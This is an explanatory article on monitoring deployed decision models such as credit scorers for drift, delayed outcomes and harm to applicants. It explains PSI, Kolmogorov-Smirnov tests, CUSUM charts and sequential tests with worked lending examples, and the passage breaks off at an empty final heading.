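# Monitoring deployed AI systems for unintended harm: drift detection, outcome tracking and human feedback

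## What is monitored after a decision model goes live, and why?

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves in production, the stage after testing when an organisation uses it on real cases. Much of the concern about harm centres on decision models, whose output decides or helps to decide how an organisation treats a person, such as whether a bank lends to her, a benefits office pays her claim or a hospital calls her back for a scan. A decision model can pass its tests and start to harm people months later. Often nothing visibly breaks, because the software keeps running and returning answers in the right format.

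### From application to outcome

Lending shows the steps clearly. An applicant fills in a form, and the lender adds data from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments. The model uses these inputs to calculate a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The lender then compares the score with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 12%, an applicant with an estimated risk of 9% gets the loan and an applicant with 15% does not, unless a member of staff overrides the recommendation. The outcome, also called the label, comes much later, when the borrower has repaid or defaulted.

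A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month and approves 6,000. It expects 5% of approved borrowers, or 300 people, to default within twelve months. Of the 10,000 applicants, 600 belong to a smaller group, such as recent immigrants.

Before launch, this lender tests its model on past loans that it left out of the training data. The test is useful, but it covers only past lending. Outcomes take twelve months to arrive, so a model that goes live in January can be trained only on loans made before the previous January, and it will then score new applicants for a year or more. In the meantime, a credit bureau may change how it records a field, staff may come to trust the scores too much or too little, and applicants may learn which answers get a loan. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry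 sources, describe the resulting faults as silent because they cause no software error. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that evaluations before release take place mostly in controlled settings, which leave out the dynamics of real use. Old loans also provide no evidence of how the new model's own decisions will affect the people who receive them.

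### Three ways to reach 360 defaults

Distribution shift, or drift, is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. In a lending model, X stands for an applicant's inputs and Y for whether the applicant defaults. P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(Y|X) is the probability of default for an applicant with given inputs. Any of these can change, and it matters a good deal which one does.

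An example with a single input, the length of a borrower's credit history, shows why. Suppose that 4,500 of the lender's 6,000 approved borrowers have long histories and default at a rate of 4%, while the other 1,500 have short histories and default at 8%. The two groups have 180 and 120 defaults, which add up to the expected 300.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the lender might start advertising to students, so that half of its approved borrowers now have short credit histories, but no individual's risk has changed. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this "pure" covariate drift, to distinguish it from changes in P(X) that come with a change in risk.

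In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same applicant now carries a different risk. If rents jump, for instance, borrowers with short credit histories, who tend to have less in savings, might default at 12% instead of 8%. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the usual example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy.

The third case, called prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in P(Y) alone. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) defines this as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In a mild recession, for example, more people default, but the defaulters have the same mix of long and short histories as earlier defaulters, and the people who repay still resemble earlier repayers.

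| | Long history | Short history | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shift | 4,500 at 4% | 1,500 at 8% | 300 |
| Covariate shift | 3,000 at 4% | 3,000 at 8% | 360 |
| Concept drift | 4,500 at 4% | 1,500 at 12% | 360 |
| Change in P(Y) alone | about 4,490 at 4.8% | about 1,510 at 9.5% | 360 |

These situations call for different responses, but a manager who sees only the last column cannot tell them apart. Under covariate shift, the model's predictions also add up to 360. The model is as accurate about each borrower as before, and a check on incoming applications would show the change immediately. Under concept drift, the predictions still add up to 300 and the applications look the same as before, so a check on inputs would not detect the change. The recession is almost as hard to detect this way, because the share of borrowers with short histories rises only from 25% to about 25.2%.

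The third case overlaps with concept drift. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X), so a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed will normally change P(Y|X) as well. *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for drift detection, counts any change in P(Y|X) as concept drift and notes how little agreement there has been on such terms. The third case is distinctive because it multiplies the odds of default by the same factor for every kind of borrower, about 1.21 in the table. The order of borrowers from safest to riskiest therefore stays the same, but every predicted probability is too low.

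Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found something close to this pattern in real loans. They trained three types of model on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, and applied them to its 2016 loans. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before. The best model's chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 65.2% on 2013 loans outside its training data and 65.9% on the 2016 loans. Random guessing would give 50%. But the predicted probabilities missed the observed default rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

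Shoeibi and colleagues then shifted all of a model's log-odds by one constant, which is the exact correction when only P(Y) changes, and the error fell to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. They took the constant from the 2016 default rate, which no lender could have known in time, so the shift helps diagnose the error but could not have been used to correct it. It also doesn't identify the cause. The dataset includes only loans with a settled result, so if defaults settle sooner than full repayments, a recent year will look worse than it was.

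### Two meanings of "feedback loop"

Some drift comes from the lender's own decisions. If it refuses most people with short credit histories, it gathers few repayment records for them. When it retrains its model on the records it has, it may keep refusing such people whatever their true risk. This is a data feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data that the organisation later uses to judge or retrain it.

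The monitoring literature also uses "feedback loop" for people reporting back. Rao and colleagues list too little research on "human-AI feedback loops" among the gaps in the field, and their examples include customer feedback and public input. Human feedback is a clearer name for this, and it covers complaints, appeals, ratings and corrections by staff. The shared phrase is unfortunate because the two tend to have opposite effects. Human feedback can supply facts that a data feedback loop can keep out of the organisation's records for years.

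### Data, accuracy, money and people

Changing data, falling accuracy, financial loss and harm to people can easily occur separately, so an organisation cannot rely on monitoring only whichever is easiest to measure. In the covariate-shift row of the table, the data changed and the lender took on 60 extra defaults with no loss of accuracy. In the concept-drift row, accuracy fell, but the lender could not have detected this from the applications.

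A model can lose one kind of accuracy and keep another. The LendingClub models still ranked applicants well but lost their calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. A lender that wants only the safest 6,000 applicants might hardly notice, because it needs only the ranking. But a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk, or refuses everyone above a fixed cut-off, would be basing those decisions on inaccurate risk estimates.

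Harm can occur while all the other measures look normal. Suppose the invented lender usually approves 360 of the 600 applicants in the smaller group, the same 60% as among everyone else. Then a data supplier changes how it codes foreign employers, and the model starts rating 60 creditworthy members of the group as too risky each month. The group's approval rate drops to 50%, but total approvals only drop from 6,000 to 5,940, which is well within normal monthly variation. The default rate among borrowers is still 5%, as the model predicted. The lender remains profitable, while 60 people a month are denied loans that most of them would have repaid. Naveed and colleagues describe the same pattern in recommendation systems, where measured accuracy can hold steady while outcomes for a protected group get worse.

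Upstart provides a real case close to this, though the evidence doesn't show harm. The US company's models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In the summer of 2025, its model tightened credit in response to signs of economic stress. Chief executive Dave Girouard said the company's risk models had moderately reduced approvals and raised interest rates, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. The company's conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter, and Girouard told investors that the model was "overreacting", as American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports. Upstart's press release (2025), however, described the platform as "performing exactly as designed" and announced a net income of $31.8 million, against a loss of $6.8 million a year earlier.

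Upstart defines the conversion rate as loans made divided by requests for a rate, so it is not an approval rate. At the previous quarter's conversion rate, the same requests would have led to nearly 69,000 more loans. Nobody has reported how many of those people the model wrongly refused, if any. Some probably turned down a more expensive offer, and others may have become riskier. A quarter's profit could not have shown how many refusals were wrong. Because 91% of loans went through without any human involvement by the company, its staff also had few chances to notice individual bad refusals.

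### The harms at issue

Wrongful refusals are hard to detect because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The opposite error, an unaffordable loan, shows up in the lender's records if the borrower defaults. But if she repays by skipping the rent or borrowing elsewhere, the records count the loan as a success. This harm can occur even when the model makes no mistake. The invented lender plans on 300 defaults a month and sets its prices accordingly, but a borrower who defaults may face debt collectors and years of bad credit.

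The danger with a fraud-detection model is that a lender or benefits office will treat an honest person as a suspect, and may withhold her money while she tries to clear her name. Unequal treatment shows up when groups are compared, since each of the 60 refusals in the smaller group might look reasonable to someone reading that file alone. Delay can do damage even when the final decision is right. If a model sends a valid benefit claim to manual review for six weeks, the office's records will show a correct approval, but the family will have gone without the payment all that time.

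### What organisations actually watch

The NIST report is the broadest recent attempt to map the field. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the material into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
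- operational: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: how people interact with it, and whether its output is transparent and of high quality
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects, including on "human flourishing"

Drift and late outcomes belong to functionality, and the collection of user feedback belongs to human factors. This scheme has no obvious category for a wrongly refused borrower. Her case might count under functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts, depending on the cause, and the teams responsible for these categories could easily all miss it.

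Rao and colleagues' main finding is that the field remains unsettled. They call best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent", and practitioners repeatedly told them that they lacked trusted standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Another pointed to a lack of requirements or incentives for companies to worry about harm to people. Banks are a partial exception, since they already check their scoring models as part of managing what they call model risk. Because the workshops collected opinions, they can show which problems practitioners feel but not how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI, such as chatbots, but state that their concepts apply to other kinds of machine learning.

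Across the 94 sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues, the most common targets of monitoring are operational performance (speed, errors and cost), changes in the inputs, safety, and changes in the model's outputs. Fairness and business impact get less attention, and few sources use human feedback as evidence. Only two sources monitor concept drift by name. Concept drift is somewhat less neglected than that figure suggests, because many sources check predictions against outcomes, which would eventually reveal it, and the review lists those checks under a separate heading.

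There is little evidence that these monitoring methods and tools work. Of the 78 sources that present one, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and most of those are product websites. Another 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated their monitoring in live production. Those evaluations mostly measured technical performance, such as how accurately or quickly a monitor detects a fault, and seldom measured later effects on people or the business.

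## How can a change in the incoming data be detected?

A lender has to wait a year for outcomes, but applications arrive every day. It can compare recent applications with earlier ones and raise an alert if they differ by more than a set amount. The comparison doesn't require outcomes, so it can cover even last week's applicants.

### Setting up a check

The lender first chooses a reference period, whose data will count as normal. It usually uses the data on which it developed the model. It then chooses a window, the period of recent applications to compare with the reference. According to Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for small and medium-sized UK lenders, most lenders produce monitoring reports monthly, but those with few applications may do better to combine months into quarters, because small samples vary a lot by chance. A longer window gives steadier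 figures but delays the result and can dilute the effect of a brief fault.

The lender also has to decide what to compare. The model's score is a natural place to start because it combines all the inputs in one number. Separate checks on income, debt and other inputs can then help locate the source of a change. Finally, the lender needs a measure of the difference and a threshold for raising an alert.

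### The population stability index

In credit scoring, the most common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides the scores into bands and works out what share of applicants falls into each band in the two periods. Then it calculates:

PSI = sum over bands of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

In this example, each of five bands held 20% of applicants in the reference period, and a larger share of applicants now falls in the riskier bands.

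| Score band | Reference | Current | Difference | ln(current / reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Safest | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | | | | | 0.135 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and changes in different bands can't cancel out. The safest band accounts for half of the total because its share halved, and the logarithm measures proportional change. The order of the bands doesn't affect PSI, so if the safest band had grown to 30% and the riskiest had shrunk to 10%, PSI would still be 0.135, even though the lender would be getting safer applicants.

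PSI also becomes infinite when a band has applicants in one period and none in the other, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out.

The PSI also depends on which earlier data is used as the reference. If one percentage point of applicants moves from the safest band to the riskiest every month, comparing each month with the previous one gives a PSI of only about 0.001. After ten months, comparing with the original data gives 0.11.

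### Where the thresholds come from

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 needs investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the lender should rebuild the model. The lender in the example above would therefore investigate its PSI of 0.135.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who also named the index. The paper calls them arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to the sample size or to any defined amount of change. Fair4All Finance describes them as an industry convention. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, puts the upper threshold at 0.2 and advises users to consider adjusting the thresholds to match the model's performance. According to a 2007 chapter in the examiners'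 manual of the US bank regulator FDIC (2024), PSI helps measure "erosion in the model's predictive power". But PSI cannot measure this directly, because its formula does not include outcomes.

Fixed PSI thresholds, such as 0.25, work badly for small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With ten bands and no real change, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 cases, 0.9% of samples of 100 and almost no samples of 500. When nothing has changed, the sample size times PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bands minus one. With ten bands and 50 cases, chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18.

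With five bands and 10,000 applicants, PSI averages 0.0004 when the data has not changed, and exceeds 0.00095 only 5% of the time. Moving one applicant in a hundred from one band to another would exceed that. Potgieter and colleagues object that the 0.25 threshold rarely detects a moderate shift in a large sample. But their example is a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, which a large sample should measure accurately, so the result should not reach 0.25.

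Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, propose adding error bars to the population stability index (PSI). Using loan applications to the consumer lender Home Credit, they calculated a weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries, with ten weeks as the reference period. PSI jumped in April 2020, but lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, so the 95% interval was very wide. A smaller rise persisted from May onwards, and its interval excluded zero, so they conclude that this was real drift.

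The persistence is good evidence, but an interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance always pushes PSI above zero. With a large reference sample, their formula gives such an interval whenever the sample size times PSI exceeds 1.96², or about 3.8. With five bands and no drift, this would happen in about 43% of weeks. Using the chi-square cut-off of 9.5 instead would reduce that to 5%.

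### Tests that compare two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't need bands. For every possible score, it compares the share of applicants at or below that score in each period, and it reports the largest gap. In the five-band example, the largest gap at a band edge is 15 percentage points, because 55% of applicants are now in the two riskiest bands, up from 40%.

With samples of n and m applicants, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)). For two samples of 10,000, that threshold is 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. If 40% of applicants scored below 600 in the reference period and 42% do now, the difference is significant. This means only that chance would rarely produce such a gap, and the change may not matter in practice. With a million applicants in each sample, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant. With 500 in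 each, the lender could miss a gap of 8 percentage points.

To deal with this, Potgieter and colleagues test whether any band has changed by more than a tolerance the lender sets in advance. This is a better test, but they recommend tying the tolerance to sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 cases and 20 bands, each band should hold 500 cases, and the threshold for the most serious alert is a shift equivalent to about 31 cases per band. That is only 0.3% of all cases, so the original problem returns.

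A lender could instead use another result from the same paper to set the tolerance by its effect on the overall default rate. If the default rate within each band stays the same, the overall rate can change by at most the tolerance times the sum of the bands' rates. For five bands with default rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 14%, which add up to 30%, a tolerance of two percentage points per band limits the change to 0.6 points.

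Another method is to train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell earlier applications from recent ones. The lender trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If the two periods are alike, it can do no better than chance and will be right about 50% of the time. With two samples of 10,000, an accuracy of about 51% would be statistically significant. Unlike separate tests on each input, a classifier can detect changes in combinations of inputs. If high incomes have become more common among young applicants and less common among older ones, separate tests on age and income might find nothing.

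### Testing hundreds of inputs

If a lender tests 200 inputs every day at the 5% level, it should expect ten significant results a day even when nothing has changed. That is about 300 a month, and staff may well start to ignore them. If the inputs are independent, the chance of a day with no significant results is about 1 in 28,000.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 inputs, each is tested at a level of 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which lowers the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% or less. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. When the invented lender compares a day's applications, about 330, with a reference sample of 10,000, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap needed for an alert rises from about 8 percentage points to about 12.

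The correction accounts only for differences that arise by chance. Applicants may really differ between the start and end of a month, or between June and December. A test will correctly detect these differences, but if the model handles them well, the alerts are still false alarms because nothing harmful has changed.

### An early comparison of methods

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of detecting a shift in data. It used two collections of images, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered them in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing many examples of one category. It changed 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and gave the tests between 10 and 10,000 images.

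The best method applied a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the image model's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 36% and 72%, and a domain classifier detected 21% and 67%. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected only 54% of small shifts.

This gives some support for monitoring a lender's scores, which requires no extra data collection. But the shifts were artificial and the data were images, which have little in common with loan applications. Monitoring a single credit score can also miss changes in a small group. In the earlier example of 60 wrongful refusals a month, moving those 60 people from one score band to another among 10,000 applicants would produce a PSI of about 0.0004, which is no more than chance produces on average.

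Rabanser and colleagues also detected harmless shifts. They used photographs of objects taken from one range of angles as the old data and photographs from the opposite range as the new. The test detected the difference, but the model was as accurate as before. They even found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers generally treat as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set tilted slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

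To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they took the images that the domain classifier most confidently identified as new, obtained the correct labels and checked the model's answers against them. This works when a person can label an image in seconds. A lender would have to wait a year to label its most unusual applicants, and could never label those it refused.

### Faults in the data pipeline

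The incoming data can also change when the applicants have not, because of a problem in the data pipeline, the software that collects, converts and combines data before the model uses it. If a supplier starts sending annual income in a field meant for monthly income, an applicant who earns 3,000 a month will appear to earn 36,000 a month. If a field goes missing, the software may fill it with zero, and the model will use the zero as if it were the applicant's real value.

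A fault of this kind affected Equifax, a large US credit bureau. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in a consent order (CFPB, 2025) that some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one, for example when working out whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. More than 600,000 people received scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), in which Equifax denied wrongdoing, the company began investigating on 22 March and fully fixed the fault on 8 April.

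An Equifax spokesperson told National Mortgage News, in *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, that the information in people's credit reports had not changed. A lender that checked only those reports would have found nothing wrong. Equifax notified lenders by the summer, months after they had used the scores. A monthly check on the scores would have mixed 16 normal days in March with 15 faulty ones, and April's results would have come after the repair. A daily check would have been more likely to catch the error, if enough of the lender's applicants were affected.

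Simple rules catch many pipeline faults more directly than comparing distributions does. The lender can count missing values, reject impossible ones, and record when each field was last updated and which version of the software produced it. The wrong Equifax scores were harder to catch this way because a score 25 points too low still looks normal.

The right response to a change in the data depends on its cause. If recorded savings fall, applicants may have less money, and the lender may need to recalibrate or retrain its model. But the same fall could occur because the software failed to match some applicants to their bank records and entered zero for their savings. In that case the lender should repair the software, because retraining the model on the false zeros would build the fault into future decisions.

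### Estimating the effect on the model

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a change affects the model by reproducing the change on older cases with known outcomes. It treats the two causes differently.

They reproduce a change in population by reweighting the old cases. In the earlier example of advertising to students, the share of borrowers with short credit histories rose from 25% to 50%, so each old case with a short history gets a weight of 2 (50/25) and each with a long history gets a weight of two-thirds (50/75). They reproduce a pipeline fault by damaging the old data in the same way. If age is missing from 60% of current records, they delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the live software does. They then run the model on the altered, reweighted cases and compare its predictions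 with the known outcomes. They can repeat the test with one fault repaired to see how much that repair would help.

They first compared two existing methods on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service, and found that each worked well only for the cause of change it assumed. Importance weighting reweights old cases, as in the student example. Optimal transport matches current records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes carry over, which suits a pipeline fault. Both methods estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false warnings. When customers' behaviour changed, the weighting estimate was off by 0.01 and the transport estimate by 0.41. When a simulated fault replaced activity data with zeros, the weighting estimate was off by 0.16 and the transport estimate by 0.05.

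Leest and colleagues then tested their combined method on several datasets with simulated faults, including one of LendingClub loans. When fields went missing from the loan data, assuming that the model's accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 6.7 percentage points. Weighting alone reduced this to 1.8 points, and the combined method reduced it to 1.5. But for F1, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error than the combined method, 2.9 points compared with 3.4.

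Leest and colleagues also followed the streaming model over twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, a large share of customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped the model little. A change in how the software recorded payment types mattered more. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect it. Performance would have fallen even without the simulated faults, and the share of customers leaving had almost doubled in a week. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but their method assumes that people with the same unaffected inputs still have the same mix of outcomes, and its estimates will be wrong when this is false. The method also requires the organisation to know which pipeline faults have occurred, and nobody has yet tested it on real faults.

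### From drift to harm

*Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk* (Forrest and Djurovic, 2025) gives a small example in which PSI is misleading in both directions. The scorecard uses two inputs to divide applicants into six categories. In the first shift, the number of applicants in one of the safest categories rose sixfold while default rates stayed roughly the same. In the second, the mix of applicants barely changed, but the default rate in one category rose from 5% to 33%. The table compares these shifts with the invented lender's from the previous section, with PSI calculated on the inputs.

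| Change | PSI | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lender advertises to students | 0.27 | None: it predicts 360 defaults and 360 occur |
| Rents rise | 0 | It predicts 300 defaults and 360 occur |
| Forrest and Djurovic, first shift | 0.75 | Refitting gives almost the same scorecard |
| Forrest and Djurovic, second shift | 0.005 | Refitting gives a very different scorecard |

Under the usual thresholds, the lender would investigate the two harmless changes and ignore the two harmful ones. Forrest and Djurovic chose a scorecard that fitted its data poorly, so their example shows that this can happen, but not how often. In practice, drift and harm may well occur together, since a recession can change both who applies and who defaults. When they do, a shift in the inputs is a useful reason to look more closely.

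Every check in this section uses only the inputs or scores calculated from them. Rising rents change neither, so no such check can detect their effect, however good its statistic. A test that raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days will still raise an alarm on only 5% of days after rents rise. To detect the change, the lender needs to know what happened to its borrowers. It could, for example, continuously test the model's errors as outcomes arrive.

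## How can worsening decisions be detected when outcomes arrive late?

The most direct way to check a lending model is to compare the defaults it predicted with the defaults that happened. The lender groups its loans into cohorts by month of issue and adds up the predicted probabilities of default in each cohort. If the model predicted 300 defaults among January's 6,000 loans and 360 of those borrowers default within twelve months, its risk estimates were too low. The comparison covers only the applicants the lender approved, and the lender's decisions may affect who repays. But it can reveal the effect of rising rents, which a check on applications cannot. It also avoids a false alarm when advertising to students brings in riskier borrowers, because the predicted total rises too.

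Totals can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model gives half of a cohort a risk of 2% and the other half 8%, which makes 60 and 240 expected defaults. If 90 and 210 occur, the total is still 300, but the safer half has defaulted 50% more often than predicted. The lender therefore needs to check calibration within separate bands of risk. It also needs to check ranking, which has worsened in this example. The chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, counting ties as half, has dropped from 66% to 61%. Checking only the ranking is not enough either, as the LendingClub models showed.

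### The cost of waiting a year

Suppose the true default rate rises from 5% to 6% in January, but the model still predicts 5%. In a cohort of 6,000 loans, the rise would add an average of 60 defaults, while the normal chance variation in the number of defaults has a standard deviation of about 17. A test at the 5% level would detect the rise about 96% of the time from January's loans alone.

The twelve-month outcomes for January's loans are not complete until the following January. By then the lender has made 72,000 loans at the higher default rate, and about 720 extra defaults have happened or can be expected. Each further month adds another 60. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for outcomes a "blind period" and points out that regulated institutions need more time after that to validate and install a replacement model.

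This period varies. According to Solozobov, card companies learn of most fraud within days or weeks, when customers report it, while insurers may wait months or years and hospitals sometimes wait years. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes constant delays, such as the lender's twelve months, from random ones, such as the time a customer takes to notice a fraudulent payment. Random delays make recent results look too good. If customers report half of all fraud within a month, a month-old batch of payments will appear to have only half its true fraud rate. The company should compare that rate with the rates for earlier batches at the same age.

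### Early signs and how they mislead

The lender can do the same with its cohorts. Suppose it normally expects 300 defaults per cohort, 60 of them within the first four months. If the default rate rises to 6% and the timing stays the same, there will be 72 in those months. The lender can't reliably detect that difference in one cohort, because chance variation is about 8 defaults. With three cohorts combined, it would detect the rise about 83% of the time. March's loans reach four months at the end of July, so the lender could find out half a year sooner than by waiting for January's final results.

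A missed first payment is an even earlier sign, but it is less closely related to default. Borrowers may miss a payment because they gave the wrong bank details or because the lender's payment software failed. Borrowers who make their first payment may also default later. If rents rise in September, people who borrowed in January may struggle to repay, but they will already have made their first payments. Payment holidays can also make missed payments rarer just as more borrowers get into difficulty.

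The timing of defaults can change too. If people who would have defaulted in month ten now default in month four, early defaults will rise even though the annual total doesn't. The lender can only find out whether an early sign still predicts default by checking it against the final outcomes, which aren't known until the full twelve months have passed.

### Why daily testing raises false alarms

Outcomes arrive a few at a time, so the lender may want to repeat its test every day. But the 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test applies only to one test on a sample whose size the lender chose in advance. If the lender tests again whenever new outcomes arrive and acts on the first significant result, each additional test raises the probability of a false alarm. That probability is about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests on a growing sample and about 32% after fifty, and it approaches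 100% if the testing never stops.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested a standard method meant to have an error rate of 10% on up to 1,000 simulated yes-or-no results. The method kept to that rate when they used it once, but soon exceeded it when they used it repeatedly.

The Bonferroni correction works poorly here because the number of tests has no limit. The lender would have to divide its 5% among an endless series of tests, for example by giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. The tenth test would then have a significance level of about 0.005%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections lose a lot of sensitivity because they don't account for successive tests sharing most of their data.

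### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page and lists it among the methods that need labels. For each cohort t, the lender calculates x(t), the number of defaults minus the number predicted, and updates a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

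The CUSUM chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k is usually half the rise that the lender wants to detect, and it keeps ordinary variation from building up in S. Because S can't fall below zero, a run of good months can't offset a later decline.

Suppose the lender wants to detect a rise in the default rate from 5% to 5.3%, which means 18 extra defaults per cohort. It sets k at 9 and h at 70.

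| Cohort | Predicted | Defaults | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 304 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 322 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 300 | 311 | 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 300 | 327 | 18 | 33 |
| 5 | 300 | 319 | 10 | 43 |
| 6 | 300 | 308 | −1 | 42 |
| 7 | 300 | 330 | 21 | 63 |
| 8 | 300 | 321 | 12 | 75 (alarm) |

No single month here is more than two standard deviations above the prediction, but together they trigger an alarm. With these settings, the chart takes about eight cohorts on average to detect a rise of this size, and gives a false alarm about once in 40 years. If the lender judged each month separately and accepted the same rate of false alarms, it would need about two years of cohorts to detect the rise. Either way, it has to wait twelve months for each cohort's outcomes.

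These figures assume that borrowers default independently. In practice, a factory closure may cause many defaults at once, so monthly totals vary more than the formula predicts and false alarms are more common. The lender should set h from the variation in its own past cohorts.

### Tests that remain valid at any time

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that the lender can check as often as it likes. The test tracks the model's average loss. The loss can be any measure of error with a fixed range, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

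Before launch, the organisation uses labelled test data to calculate an upper limit on the model's true error rate. It then chooses a tolerance, the increase it is willing to ignore. As outcomes arrive, it calculates a lower limit on the average error rate since launch, and raises an alarm when this exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. For example, if the upper limit is 11% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, it raises the alarm when the lower limit passes 16%. The lower limit starts far below the observed error rate and moves closer to it as more outcomes arrive.

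The formula for the lower limit makes it unlikely that the limit will ever exceed the true average. If each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the data keeps drifting. But the lower limit must be lower than one designed for a single test, so it takes more outcomes to raise an alarm.

They tried the test on images of handwritten digits that had been blurred, moved within the frame or overlaid with zigzags, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only the moved digits consistently triggered an alarm, although moving them is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. The test raised no alarm for other changes that did little damage, though a check on the inputs could well have flagged them.

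An average taken since launch is slow to reflect recent changes. If twelve cohorts default at 5% and later ones at 6%, the average needs another twelve cohorts to reach 5.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test crosses its threshold. This method no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but if each monthly test has a 1% error rate, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 months. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

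The choice of loss also matters. A common one is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. In the earlier example of borrowers with long and short credit histories, the average loss rises from 0.047 to 0.056 both when rents rise and when the lender advertises to students. In the student case, it rises only because the mix of borrowers shifts toward riskier ones, whose outcomes are harder to predict. A lender that wants to tell the two cases apart should track the gap between predicted and actual defaults instead.

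### Making a few labels go further

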